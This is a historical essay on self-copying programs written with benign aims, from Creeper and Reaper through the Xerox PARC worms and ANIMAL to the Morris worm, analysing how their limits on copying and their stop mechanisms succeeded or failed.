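# Well-intentioned self-spreading programs that caused harm, from the Xerox PARC worms to Welchia

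## Programs that copy themselves, and Creeper and Reaper

A self-copying program makes copies of itself and starts them running, usually on other computers. The early examples came from research laboratories, although most people know the idea through crime and vandalism. Since the 1970s, people have written such programs for respectable reasons: to spread a calculation over idle machines, to test an idea, or to repair computers that another program had broken into. Several of these programs crashed computers or blocked networks. As far as anyone can tell, most of their authors did not want that, and some had taken precautions against it.

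### Moving, copying and doubling

A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. A virus also copies itself, but it attaches to other programs or to disks and spreads when somebody runs the program or passes on the disk. A mobile program moves from one computer to another without leaving a copy behind. Any computer running a copy is a host.

To move, a program has to send a copy of itself to the next machine and then delete itself from the old one. A worm skips the deletion, so the number of copies can grow very large instead of staying at one.

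If a worm makes one copy of itself every hour, and every copy does the same, there are two copies after one hour, four after two hours, and 2ⁿ after *n* hours. That makes 1,024 copies after ten hours and 1,048,576 after twenty. A mobile program that jumps once an hour has visited at most 21 computers after twenty hours, and there is still only one copy of it. If the author discovers a mistake at the end of the tenth hour, there is one mobile program to find and fix, but there are 1,024 copies of the worm, on machines the author may never have heard of. An hour later there are twice as many. Real worms slow down as they run out of new computers, unless several copies pile up on the same one. But in the early hours, when an author might have a chance to step in, their growth can be close to this doubling.

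A worm needs a way to find other computers and a way to get a copy running on them. Many worms find computers by scanning, which means sending messages to many network addresses. Some networks have a service that accepts a program from another computer and starts it, which a worm can use to run its copy. Where there is no such service, a worm can use a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider run code on a computer. A patch is a software change that fixes a vulnerability.

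### Where the good purpose sits

A worm's payload is whatever it does on a host apart from spreading, such as displaying a picture, working on part of a calculation, deleting files or installing a patch. If a worm has a good purpose, the payload serves it. Separate code finds the next computer, sends the copy and starts it.

Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, made this distinction in their own software, which ran on office computers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). One mechanism gathered the machines and kept the set complete, and they built the user programs on top of it. This is convenient for programmers because the same copying code can carry almost anything. But the copying code also behaves the same whatever it carries. If a helpful payload replaces a harmful one, the worm still sends the same messages to the same addresses at the same rate, and any bug in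 the copying code remains.

The two parts are not completely independent. A payload that patches the vulnerability the worm came in through also shuts out later copies, and a large payload takes longer to send. These effects come from the payload itself, and the author's motives affect the spread only through whatever limits the author managed to build in.

So good intentions take effect only if the programmer can control where the copies run, how many there are, what they do, when they stop, and how they are corrected. These are the five things to check in any particular case.

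- How many copies exist, both across the network and on any one host.
- How fast they spread. A limit that a person has to enforce by hand is not worth much if the number of copies doubles every few minutes.
- What they do to others, including people whose computers never run a copy but share a network with computers that do.
- Whether anyone can stop the copies, or change them, after release.
- Whether the owners of the hosts agreed.

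An author can have some of these without the others. For example, every owner might agree to run a program that then fills the network with traffic. Another program might be easy to stop but run on computers whose owners never wanted it.

The stated purposes of these programs fall roughly into useful work, demonstration and repair. The PARC worms did useful work on idle machines, and Creeper, described below, was a demonstration. A repair worm is one said to remove another infection or close a security hole, as Welchia did in 2003. Repair worms are also called "white worms", "anti-worms", "good worms" and "nematodes". Often the only evidence of a program's purpose is its author's word or what the code appears to do.

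The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a character releases a "tapeworm" into a computer network. He admits that he no longer knows exactly what it contains, since it picks up more material as it goes. Nobody can kill it while the network exists. Shoch and Hupp used these passages as epigraphs, and they thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out the novel when they began their experiments. They considered Brunner's version rather disturbing and well beyond anything they could build. Creeper first ran before the novel was published, when such programs were not yet called worms.

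### Creeper, a program that moved

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in the early 1970s at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. BBN had developed TENEX, an operating system for large shared computers, and had just connected TENEX machines to the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's experimental network and the forerunner of the internet. Thomas was studying how programs might use several of these computers together.

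Shoch and Hupp describe Creeper as a program that moved between TENEX machines, using one at a time. It started to print a file on one machine, stopped, found another and opened a connection to it. Then it transferred itself across, along with its files and a record of its progress, and started running there.

Thomas's own description of Creeper is shorter, taking up two paragraphs of *Natural Communication with Computers. Volume III. Distributed Computation Research at BBN* (Sutherland and Thomas, 1974), a 70-page final report to the project's sponsor. Sutherland and Thomas call Creeper a demonstration program that could migrate between computers "while performing its simple task". The task itself was unimportant, because Thomas wanted to show that a running program could move to another machine, along with its open files, without interrupting its work.

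Moving a job to another computer could be useful if that computer had become less busy since the job began, or if the job's current computer was about to shut down. Ray Tomlinson, Thomas's colleague at BBN and the inventor of network email, gave another example in a 2014 email interview, which OSNews republished in 2016 after his death. When people on the east coast are at work, it is still early morning on the west coast and the computers there have spare capacity. Tomlinson wrote that Creeper, however, "moved because it could, not because it was advantageous to do so".

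According to Sutherland and Thomas, BBN found the details of moving a job fairly straightforward, but still had to work out when a job should move and who or what should decide. Creeper also showed them a gap in how computers admitted users. A person logs in with a name and a password, but a program that arrives by itself has nobody at a keyboard, so the receiving machine needs another way to establish who the program is acting for. Sutherland and Thomas had a proposal for this but had not finished working it out.

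In a more general passage on distributed systems, they warn that a task somebody believes to be simple could easily trigger "a large amount of activity" in many machines. Users would therefore need a way to set how far a task extends and how persistently the system pursues it, and convenient ways to start, control and stop programs that run on several computers. The warning is not about Creeper, and no self-copying program appears in the report. It still describes the control problem fairly, and it comes from one of the first people who could have run into it.

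Thomas's Creeper hardly had that problem itself. It was a mobile program, so the number of copies was one.

### Tomlinson's version, and Reaper

Tomlinson then changed Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself instead of just moving, which made it a worm under the definitions above. He kept no code, and nobody seems to know what determined whether Creeper copied itself or moved.

More than forty years later, he could not remember exactly why copying had interested him. His best guess was that he had imagined a program that, while analysing some data, would find a reference to more data on a different computer. It would create a second copy of itself to analyse that data and continue with its own. Each copy would end when its analysis was done, so in principle nobody would have to track down and remove the copies.

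But Tomlinson added that software has bugs, and a copy might fail to notice that it had already been to a data set and keep copying itself and jumping from site to site forever. He said this possibility led to Reaper, a program that travelled through the network looking for copies of Creeper. When Reaper found a copy, it logged the copy out, ending the session in which it was running on the shared computer.

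That makes Reaper sound like a safety measure. But when asked later in the same interview why he wrote it, Tomlinson said it was purely for the satisfaction of having done it. Both answers can be true, since a programmer may see a hazard and also enjoy the puzzle. Retellings tend to mention only the hazard. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, a note for the security training institute SANS that checks the Creeper legend against its sources, writes that Tomlinson created Reaper because it was necessary to prevent trouble from bugs. The interview does not quite support "necessary", and there is no sign that a copy of Creeper ever spread out of control.

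Creeper and Reaper both used RSEXEC, the Resource Sharing Executive, BBN's software for making separate TENEX machines work together. Through RSEXEC, a program could package itself with its data and move to another computer, where a second instance of RSEXEC would unpack and start it. Neither program had to exploit a vulnerability, because the receiving machine was running software designed to accept such programs.

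### How good the records are

The evidence for this history is thin. Creeper's author wrote the 1974 report soon after the events, but it covers only the version that moved, not Tomlinson's changes or Reaper. Shoch and Hupp wrote in 1982 and were not at BBN. They pieced their history together with help from friends who had worked on the ARPANET, and they warn that it "is probably not complete or fully accurate". Tomlinson was there, but he was answering questions four decades later and says he had forgotten some of it. He and Shoch and Hupp agree on the main sequence, in which Creeper moves, a later version copies itself, and Reaper removes the copies.

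The figure of 28 computers is an upper limit, not a count of the machines Creeper reached. Tomlinson said that Creeper could have visited no more than 28 machines because that was how many ARPANET sites ran TENEX at the time. Sutherland and Thomas count only four TENEX machines on the network when their project began in 1971, with several more expected. If Creeper first ran in 1971, the year Kopriva gives, it probably had far fewer than 28 machines to visit. The larger number may belong to a later run, or Tomlinson may have been remembering a later network.

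The evidence that the operators agreed also comes from Tomlinson. He called the people who ran the other machines collaborators and said that BBN had needed their permission to install RSEXEC. Kopriva writes of "full agreement and cooperation" from all of them, but he lists the Tomlinson interview among his sources, so his account is not independent evidence. Permission to install RSEXEC was permission for a service that runs visiting programs, and it is unclear whether each operator also agreed to Creeper specifically. The question may never have come up in such a small group.

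None of the sources describes any damage from Creeper. When asked whether it had caused unintended problems on any machine, Tomlinson said no. He explained that BBN ran it only a few times, mostly on its own computers for debugging, then a couple of times across the wider network to make sure it worked and a couple of times for the demonstration. The 1974 report doesn't mention damage either, but this is weak evidence, because a final report to a sponsor would be unlikely to include an embarrassing accident. Shoch and Hupp also don't mention any harm from Creeper, though they were willing to describe harm done by their own programs.

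By the early 1980s, programmers were telling a version of the story that nothing from BBN supports. In it, Creeper multiplied through a company's network until its copies crowded out useful work, and Reaper then removed them.

### "First virus" and "first antivirus"

By contrast, the popular press mostly calls Creeper a virus. Scientific American's *Electronic Pathogens* describes it as a virus that infected the ARPANET, though not a malicious one. Engadget's *Creeper, the first computer virus, is 40 years young today* (2011) describes it as "messing with people's printers" and calls Reaper the first antivirus software.

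Creeper was not a virus in the ordinary sense, since neither version attached itself to other programs or to disks. Fred Cohen's later formal definition of a virus is wide enough to include worms, but that is not the sense meant in the headlines. Tomlinson classed Creeper as a worm because it carried itself from machine to machine. He also objected to the word "infected", saying Creeper was "more like an allergy test than a common cold".

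It is harder to judge whether Creeper came first. Shoch and Hupp say only that it was one of the first programs to move by itself through the ARPANET. Kopriva thinks it was probably the first worm, and a harmless one, but notes that somebody may have written a program that multiplied on a single computer as early as 1969. He may well be right about the worm, but if so, the credit belongs to Tomlinson's version, which copied itself, and nobody has a date for that version. The anniversaries celebrate the version that only moved, and Kopriva could find no reliable source for a specific day in 1971.

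Whether Reaper was an antivirus program depends, as Kopriva says, on how one defines the term. Reaper did remove unwanted copies of a program, but only of one program, which its author understood because he had written part of it. There is no record that Reaper protected a computer against anything that arrived later. Kopriva prefers to call it the first nematode, a worm that removes another worm. That also seems slightly off, because a worm copies itself. Shoch and Hupp say that Reaper moved through the network, but neither they nor Tomlinson say that it copied itself.

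### A remedy through the same network

The records do support one claim about the pair, that the earliest known remedy for a copying program was another program sent through the same network. This was a natural thing to try because the copies might be on computers hundreds of miles apart, and the network that had carried them there could carry a program to remove them just as quickly.

Tomlinson said that one difficulty with Reaper was determining when it had finished its job. He had it keep track of the computers it had visited. With only 28 or so, he said, visiting them all would be fairly trivial unless the network became disconnected.

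Even on a connected network, visiting every computer once may not be enough to remove Creeper. If Reaper clears the fifth machine and moves on to the sixth, a copy of Creeper on the ninth could then copy itself to the fifth. Reaper would remove the copy on the ninth, finish its list and stop, leaving the copy on the fifth still running. If the number of copies then doubled at every step, there would be 32 after five steps, more than enough for every machine on the list. Reaper would have to make further rounds until it found no more copies, or stay on each machine to keep Creeper out. Tomlinson did not say whether it did either.

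At BBN this hardly mattered. The network was so small that a person could have telephoned every site. The operators knew about the experiment, the runs were few, and Tomlinson had written both Reaper and the copying code it was meant to remove. These circumstances kept Creeper under control, much more than anything known about the program itself. When the interviewer asked Tomlinson whether something like Reaper could clear modern networks of malicious programs, he replied that he had thought about it for about 45 seconds and did not think it was practical.

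## Limiting the number of copies in the Xerox PARC worms

BBN ran Creeper only a handful of times, so nobody there had to find out whether a program could limit its own copies to a chosen number. Shoch and Hupp faced that problem when they built worms that ran unattended on an office network. Each worm carried a target number of machines to occupy. One night early in the experiments, a worm meant to use only a few machines crashed about a hundred.

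This work is at least two years older than the 1982 article through which most people know it. Shoch and Hupp (1980) summarised the experiments, from a simple test program to a real-time animation system, in the technical report *Notes on the "Worm" programs*. They finished the report in May 1980, revised it in September and prepared it for a workshop in December. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the computer scientist Spafford dates the experiments to the late 1970s.

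### Idle computers, and how a worm filled them

PARC had more than 100 single-user office computers, called Altos, on one Ethernet, a local network that let any machine in the building send messages to any other. According to Cox (2008), in *Worms and Distributed Computations*, many Altos were free at night because each had memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. An idle Alto ran a memory diagnostic, a program that tests the memory for faults. Shoch and Hupp came to see the building as "a 100-element multiprocessor, in search of a program to run".

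The Xerox PARC researchers imagined a computation that would spread across idle machines at night and shrink back to one or two of them in the morning, keeping its intermediate results. One researcher called such computations "vampire programs".

Shoch and Hupp used the word "worm" for a whole set of cooperating copies, and "segment" for the copy on one machine. A worm with a target of three was complete when three machines were running segments. It added a machine like this:

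1. A segment sends a short message to another machine to find out whether it is idle. It starts from its own network number and works upward through the addresses, one machine at a time.
2. If that machine is running the memory diagnostic, the diagnostic replies that it is idle.
3. The segment asks the machine to restart and load a program over the network, and names itself as the place to load it from.
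4. The machine restarts and requests the program through PARC's ordinary start-up procedure. The segment sends a copy of the program it is running, along with its current data.
5. The new copy first runs some initialization code, which sets whatever differs between machines, such as the machine's own number. Then it looks for the next machine, if the worm is still short of one.

The worm needed no vulnerability to copy itself to another Alto, because the Alto loaded it the same way it loaded a program from one of PARC's servers, except that a segment of the worm acted as the server.

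To keep track of one another, the running segments each keep a list of all the others and regularly send every one of them a status report. With *n* segments, each one sends *n* − 1 reports, so a full round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. Sending one message to a chosen group would have taken fewer messages, but PARC's experimental Ethernet had no direct way to do that.

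Shoch and Hupp could accept this because many of their worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of a machine. When a job needed more machines, they could use several small worms together. For example, 33 worms of three segments each would occupy 99 machines and exchange only 198 status reports per round, though something would have to coordinate the worms.

If a segment stopped reporting for some time, the others treated it as dead and removed it from their lists. One of them was then assigned to find a replacement, and the five steps began again. This let a worm keep running when somebody restarted an Alto to do some work. It also meant that, for as long as a worm ran, it would try to make another copy whenever its count fell below the target, so the number of machines it used depended on that count being right.

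### The precautions

A segment could use an idle machine only if the machine accepted its request. Nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart or take control away from a running program. So a worm could not interrupt someone at work, and users could always take a machine back by restarting it.

The memory diagnostic running on an idle Alto, rather than a person, accepted the worm. Shoch and Hupp write that running a worm depended on the cooperation of many users, who needed some confidence in the judgment of the people whose programs might enter their machines. They don't describe asking each user for permission, but they could assure users that a worm wouldn't write to their disks. People sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle Alto, and writing on it would have been, in their words, "a profoundly antisocial act". None of the worm programs included a disk driver, the code that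 a program needs to use a disk, so the risk to a disk was no greater than if its owner had left it in the machine while the memory diagnostic ran.

The target size was the third precaution, at least in effect, since a complete worm had no reason to look for more machines.

Finally, they included a stop command, a special packet that a separate control program could send to stop every running worm, no matter what else it was doing. They added it because of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern" that something might go wrong.

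### The night of the crash

Researchers at Xerox PARC left a small worm running overnight on only a few machines. Its only job was to exercise the worm mechanism.

When the researchers came back in the morning, dozens of Altos had apparently crashed. If someone restarted the memory diagnostic on one of them, it ran only briefly before the worm took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. Each crash left the worm one segment short, so it searched for another machine.

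Some segments were clearly still running, but the building was large and nobody knew which machines they were on. Some of the Altos that worms could use were in rooms that were locked that morning, so nobody could stop those by hand. Shoch and Hupp say that at this point one begins to imagine a scene from Brunner's novel, with people chasing a worm around the building as it keeps moving.

Then they sent the stop packet, and all worm activity stopped. The worm had left "100 dead machines scattered around the building". The article doesn't explain why the count rose from dozens to 100. More machines may have crashed in the meantime, or 100 may be a round number for nearly every Alto they had.

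Nobody established the cause. Shoch and Hupp speculated that a copy of the program had been corrupted as it moved between machines, so its initialization code failed and the worm could not add a healthy new segment. This fits the symptoms fairly well, since a new copy runs its initialization code first. But the explanation is incomplete, because a copy with damaged initialization code should also have crashed on arrival. If Shoch and Hupp were right about the corruption, some segment must have kept running while it sent out bad copies, perhaps because the damage only showed up on the next machine.

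Whatever the cause, the target size did not contain the failure and probably made it spread. Suppose the target is three and only two segments are working. They load the program into machine 40, which crashes. The count is still two, so they try machine 41, which also crashes, and then 42. The worm never has more than two working segments, so it keeps trying and can crash every idle machine in the building. A limit on failed attempts might have stopped this, but Shoch and Hupp don't mention one.

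The idle machines' agreement was no protection either. Each time somebody restarted the diagnostic, it replied, correctly, that the machine was free.

Leaving out the disk driver probably helped. Shoch and Hupp write that they had not yet found a worm program trying to write to a local disk. The machines had also been idle, so people presumably lost the use of their computers for part of a morning but did not lose files or work in progress.

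### What the stop packet could reach

The stop packet reached every running segment with one message, including those behind locked doors, which nobody could have done on foot. Shoch and Hupp did not need to know where any of the segments were. The packet also made restarting the machines worthwhile, because they would no longer crash again straight away.

But a crashed Alto could not receive it. With no program running, the machine had no access to the network, and Shoch and Hupp could not restart it remotely. This design prevented a worm from taking an Alto away from its user, but it also meant that someone had to restart each crashed machine in person. If each restart took two minutes, one person would have needed more than three hours to restart a hundred machines.

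The stop packet the researchers had prepared also had no effect until somebody sent it. The worm had all night to spread through the building before they arrived and saw the result.

### How a worm without faults can grow

A worm could exceed its target size even if every copy worked correctly. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of an Ethernet cable. A repeater in the middle passes signals from one half of the cable to the other.

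If somebody disconnects the repeater between the two machines, A and B, each stops receiving reports from the other. After a while, each segment treats the other as dead and replaces it with a new segment on another machine on its own side. There are now two complete worms, one on A and C and the other on B and D. When somebody reconnects the repeater, the worms occupy four machines instead of two, although every segment has followed its instructions.

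The same thing can happen to a worm of any size. If a break leaves parts of a ten-segment worm on both sides, and both sides have enough idle machines, each part can grow back to ten segments. A worm that spans two networks can split like this when the gateway between them goes down for a while.

A segment cannot count the other segments directly and must rely on the reports it receives. If segment B stops reporting to segment A, B may have crashed, a user may have restarted its machine, or a broken connection may be blocking its reports while it keeps running. A cannot tell these cases apart, but it should find a replacement only in the first two.

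A connection that works in only one direction causes similar trouble. Suppose segment A's messages reach segment B, but B's don't reach A. B has a full set of reports, so it does nothing. A treats B as lost and looks for another machine. The two segments now have different lists of which segments belong to the worm.

A segment could wait longer before declaring another segment dead, which would reduce false alarms but delay the replacement of segments that had really died. Suppose, for illustration, that the network loses one status report in a hundred at random. A worm of 100 segments, which sends 9,900 reports per round, would then lose about 99 of them each round. If one missing report were enough to declare a segment dead, each loss would cause a false alarm. If it took three missing reports in a row, there would be only about one false alarm every hundred rounds, because 9,900 × 0.01³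 is roughly 0.01, but a dead segment would go unreplaced for three rounds.

Some of Shoch and Hupp's worms were what they called "high strung". Such a worm might declare a segment gone after one lost packet and find a new one, and if the old segment turned out to be still there, the worm had to get rid of it later. Other worms reacted so slowly that they were always below strength, and some of those died out. The unstable worms, which suddenly seemed to grow out of control, were worse. In 1982 Shoch and Hupp still did not fully understand the cause, but they had identified broken and one-way connections as two circumstances that could trigger the growth.

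They made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. Under one new rule, a segment that continually had trouble receiving reports from the others treated itself as the cause and shut down. In the one-way example, A might then shut down instead of recruiting another machine. The rule will sometimes remove a working segment, but the others can replace it, and a missing segment does less harm than a surplus one that keeps recruiting.

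### The worm watcher

All of these checks relied on information each segment could gather itself. Shoch and Hupp therefore wrote a program separate from the worms, the "worm watcher", to monitor the whole local network. If a worm grew beyond certain limits, the watcher could automatically cut it back or shut it down. This made up for the main weakness of the stop packet, which needed a person to notice the problem first.

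The watcher also kept a log of changes in the state of individual segments, which Shoch and Hupp found invaluable for working out afterwards what had gone wrong with a worm, when and why. They seem to have had no such log on the night of the crash, although the article doesn't say when they wrote the watcher. It also doesn't say whether the watcher ever had to shut down a runaway worm.

A watcher might not have caught every failure. If the overnight worm had only a few working segments at any moment, a watcher that only counted them would have detected nothing unusual. It would have had to track how many machines the worm was going through, which the log could have shown. While a repeater was disconnected, a watcher on one half of the cable presumably could not have monitored the other half, so it would have detected the extra segments only when the two halves were reconnected.

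### What the worms were for

Shoch and Hupp built five applications on this mechanism, partly to test it and partly because some jobs needed many machines.

The first was the "existential worm", whose only purpose was to stay running, though it could display a short message. Users did not reclaim their machines often enough to test the replacement code thoroughly, so Shoch and Hupp added a timer that ended each segment after a random interval. The worm that ran on the night of the crash sounds like this one, but the article does not identify it.

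The "billboard worm" put a picture on screens throughout the building. Shoch and Hupp used it to greet people in the morning with a cartoon of the day.

The alarm clock worm was more complicated because its segments had to share data. A user could ask it for a wake-up call, and at the right time it would ring the user's telephone through a server that normally handled outgoing terminal connections. Every segment held the full list of calls, so none would be lost if one machine failed. Before making a call, a segment notified the others, and it notified them again afterwards so they could delete the entry. Shoch and Hupp describe this as mainly a demonstration, and they did not try to work out everything that can go wrong when several machines keep copies of the same list.

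For animation, a controlling machine outside the worm sent out the coordinates of the objects in a scene. Each segment computed a finished frame and sent it back for display. The programmers tried this with a walk through a cave and with bouncing, rotating cubes. The controlling machine started one worm that launched several others, each with three segments. This gathered machines faster than a single large worm, which would have looked for idle machines one after another. The programmers set the number of worms in advance.

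The most convincing use of a worm was to test the Ethernet. Shoch and Hupp knew that some pairs of Altos had more trouble exchanging messages than others. To measure this, they needed to run a test program on every available machine, which would have been very awkward to start by hand. A three-segment worm could find the idle machines and load the program into them, and some tests used as many as 120 machines. Each machine then tried to exchange packets with every other and reported the results to a control computer. One such test produced traffic between 11,396 pairs of senders and receivers.

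During the measurements, the researchers switched off the code that replaced lost segments so that it would not affect the results. The worm could not grow while this code was off. If any machines failed, the researchers could turn the code back on afterwards to replace the lost segments.

Ending a test could cause trouble even when every copy had behaved properly and there were only as many as Shoch and Hupp wanted. Each machine had to fetch the memory diagnostic again from one of PARC's boot servers, which supplied programs to machines as they started up. If 120 machines asked at once, a server might not be able to handle all the requests, and the simple start-up procedure did not always recover from errors. Each machine therefore waited for a more or less random time before it restarted.

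### The experiments went on

The worms' later record is much better than the crash suggests. Shoch and Hupp report that after the initial test period the worms ran "flawlessly" until somebody deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks, and they let one run for more than a month. "Flawlessly" is their own judgment, and they don't say how many worms they ran or how large the long-running ones were. Still, they had been frank about the earlier failures, and a worm that runs for a month runs through many nights like the night of the crash.

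Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, gives a different account of how the experiments ended. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, he includes the PARC worm among his good examples of self-copying programs, but writes that worms left running overnight often got out of control and that corrupted copies crashed machines across the entire network. He writes that this "forced the two researchers to stop the experiments".

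The article he cites contradicts the last part. It places the crash early in the experiments, then describes improved controls and worms that ran for weeks. It doesn't say that the failures ended the work, or when or why the work ended. Bontchev also dates the program to 1982, but the technical report was almost two years old by then.

His other claims are closer to the record but too strong. The article mentions unstable worms but describes only one night of mass crashes, which is weak support for "often". He states as fact that copies were corrupted, but Shoch and Hupp offered this as a guess. He may well be right that the worms could not check whether a copy was intact, since the article mentions no such check. If corruption did cause the crashes, a check might have prevented them.

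The press had exaggerated in another direction even before the 1982 article came out. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers*, from October 1981, wrongly describes an "aggressively invasive" program that destroys whatever the computers on a network are running. By design, a segment could load only on an idle machine. The newspaper got the overnight failure and the worm watcher broadly right, and it reassured readers that the worm was unlikely to escape because it worked only with Ethernet and the kind of computer Shoch and Hupp were using. They had written the worms for the Alto, and other kinds of computer could not run them, so this limit did not depend on the target size or the stop packet.

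## Limiting repeated copying in ANIMAL and the Morris worm

The PARC worms were designed to control the total number of copies across a network. A program can also limit its spread by checking each location for an existing copy before adding another, which requires no list of other copies and no status reports. ANIMAL, a computer game, had a check of this kind in 1975, and it worked. The Morris worm of November 1988 also had one, but within hours the worm had made computers across the United States too slow to use.

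### ANIMAL and PERVADE

In ANIMAL, the player thinks of an animal and the program tries to guess it by asking questions. In *The Animal Episode*, Walker describes writing his version in April 1974 for a Univac mainframe at the engineering company where he worked. It was popular, and people at other Univac sites asked for copies. For each request he had to write a magnetic tape and mail it, which he found "a drag".

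So in January 1975 he wrote PERVADE, a routine that any program could include. While the player answered questions, PERVADE ran separately and checked every directory the player had access to. If a directory had no copy of ANIMAL, or an older version, PERVADE put the current version there. If the current version was already present, it left the directory unchanged. It was also designed to avoid overwriting an unrelated program with the same name.

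Some directories belonged to several users, so when one of them played ANIMAL, it was copied to where the others would find it. Eventually somebody with special privileges played, and PERVADE could copy the game into the system library, which everyone used. It then took days to reach every directory on the machine. Tapes carried ANIMAL to other computers. About a week after Walker released it in San Francisco, it was well established on another of the company's computers near Washington, D.C., and within a month or so it was at numerous Univac sites. Several people told Walker it had come on Univac's own software tapes. He never confirmed this but did not doubt it. Because ANIMAL needed people to run it or pass on a tape, it spread more like a virus than a worm, although it did not attach itself to other programs.

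The check limited ANIMAL to one copy per directory, however often people played, and a new version replaced the old one. A copy that nobody was playing took up a little disk space but no processor time.

Walker records no lost data or full disks, but he does record one nuisance. If a user typed only the name of a directory, the Univac system ran the program most recently put there. Engineers near Washington relied on this, and some who expected a thermal design program were asked to think of an animal. The check was limiting the number of copies as intended, but a single copy was enough to cause this problem.

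This is Walker's own account, written ten years later, but he enclosed one from the time and says that dozens of people could confirm the details. According to a 1990 book, ANIMAL used up a system's disk space, but Walker notes that the book cites no original source. He says the managers of the affected systems were amused. He had wanted them to think about what a malicious program could have done in the same way, but almost none of them did. The players chose to play the game but did not know about PERVADE.

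Some of Walker's colleagues discussed getting rid of ANIMAL with a new version that would replace all the others and then delete itself on a set date. Walker objected that a single old copy on an archive tape could start the spread again. The question became moot in 1976, when Univac released a new operating system that changed the format of the tables PERVADE examined. With the new format, PERVADE's checks indicated that it could not safely copy ANIMAL anywhere, so the copying stopped, though the game still worked.

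Nobody had planned for the change to stop PERVADE. Univac had designed it before PERVADE existed, and Walker had moved on to other work. The copying stopped partly because Walker had written PERVADE to copy nothing unless its checks succeeded, whereas the Morris worm kept copying itself when its checks failed.

### What is known of Morris's purpose

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm could run on two common kinds of computer, Sun 3 and VAX machines, if they used Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It got in through flaws in a mail program and in "finger", a service that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and used settings that let people move between computers without one.

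The Second Circuit's opinion upholding Morris's conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), contains the most direct statement of his purpose. The court wrote that he wanted to demonstrate the inadequacy of security on computer networks, and that the worm was supposed to take little computer time and not interfere with normal use. It did not have to decide whether this was true, because it held that the law required intent only for the unauthorized access, not for the damage.

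Spafford (1988) wrote *The Internet Worm Program* within weeks of the worm's release, working only from its code. He found that the worm sent nothing from the computers it entered except copies of itself, and that it wrote files only while installing itself. He concluded that it was "benign in intent" if there was only one version. He also wrote in the report that its author designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop.

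In a later report, *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford is more guarded about the motive, which he says "remains a mystery". He is puzzled that so many people assumed the worm was a demonstration or a harmless experiment. He allows that the worm's author may have meant to clog the Internet, and that the lack of damage may have been an accident.

Cornell held its own inquiry. According to Spafford's summary, the report from the provost's office names Morris as the worm's author, calls his actions unethical, and says he should have known from past experience that they were wrong. Spafford writes that the report also says comments in Morris's code suggested "even more sinister possibilities" than clogging the network, but he does not say what they were.

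The court attributes a fairly respectable purpose to Morris, Cornell mainly criticizes his conduct, and Spafford declines to infer a motive. The court's account deserves some weight because it came last and the court had the record of a jury trial. But the court also wrote that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from, and made it hard to read so that other programmers could not easily kill it. He may still have intended a demonstration, but these precautions meant that the people it was aimed at had no say in it.

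The Morris worm's limit on copies doesn't show whether its author meant well, because someone who only wanted to stay hidden would have wanted the limit too. According to the Second Circuit, several copies on one computer would slow the computer down and make the worm easier to detect.

### The duplicate check, and the one in seven

As the Second Circuit describes it, the worm was to "ask" each computer whether it already had a copy, and to copy itself only if the answer was no. Programmers who reconstructed the code found something less tidy. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, explains that the check came after the new copy had arrived:

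1. The new copy starts running and tries to break into at least one other computer.
2. It draws a random number. One time in seven, it skips the check and never takes part in one again.
3. Otherwise it looks for a copy already running on the same computer. If it finds one, the two exchange random numbers, which decide like a coin toss which of them must quit.
4. The loser does not quit at once. It keeps running until it has tried more than ten words from a built-in list as passwords for the accounts on that computer.

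Morris wrote the one-in-seven exception to get around computers that falsely answered yes, because he worried that other programmers would set theirs up that way to keep the worm out. A false yes would in effect have let an owner refuse the worm.

Some copies also escaped the check in a way Morris had not intended. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis by a team at MIT (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), describes what happened when several copies reached a clean computer within a few seconds of each other. Each looked for an existing copy, found none, and tried to become the one that listens for newcomers. Only one could succeed. The others gave up trying but kept running, and no later check could detect them.

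The same thing could happen on a slow computer, because a copy that waited too long for a reply treated the silence as an error and carried on. The check was therefore least reliable where it was most needed, since extra copies slowed the computer and caused more checks to fail.

### How copies accumulated

Even without these errors, letting one copy in seven persist regardless of the check was enough to cause trouble. If copies reach a host *k* times, about *k*/7 of them accumulate this way. After 70 arrivals, that is about 10 copies, give or take three or so by chance. The other 60 go through the check, which should eventually leave one of them, for a total of about 11.

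The worm could try to infect the same computer many times. Spafford reports that one computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from machines at Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies would have persisted.

Each copy that kept running also spread more copies to other computers. A copy kept a record of the computers it had already entered and normally left those alone for 12 hours, but it did not pass this record on to new copies. As Seeley points out, the new copies therefore kept trying to get back into the computer they had come from, and into each other's.

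If *n* computers can all break into one another, a persisting copy sends one new copy to each of the other *n* − 1 computers, and about (*n* − 1)/7 of those persist and start again with empty records. With eight computers, each persisting copy leaves one successor on average, so the numbers hold roughly steady. With 50, each leaves seven, so one copy leads to 7, then 49, then 343. The third round alone produces about seven persisting copies per computer. This calculation is rough. Real networks were less regular and not every attack succeeded, but it also leaves out copies that had lost the coin toss and were still spreading.

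The Morris worm did harm without carrying a payload. According to Seeley, it did not delete or change anybody's files, install hidden programs or pass on the passwords it guessed. A single copy was idle much of the time, but when active it guessed passwords and attacked other computers, and dozens of copies doing this left a computer little time for other work.

Seeley recorded what happened to the main computer in his department at the University of Utah. The load in the table is the average number of jobs waiting to run. It was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening, and users noticed delays when it reached 5.

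| Minutes after infection | State of the computer |
|---|---|
| 32 | load of 5 |
| 52 | load of 7 |
| 72 | load of 16 |
| 77 | limit of 100 active processes reached, computer unusable |

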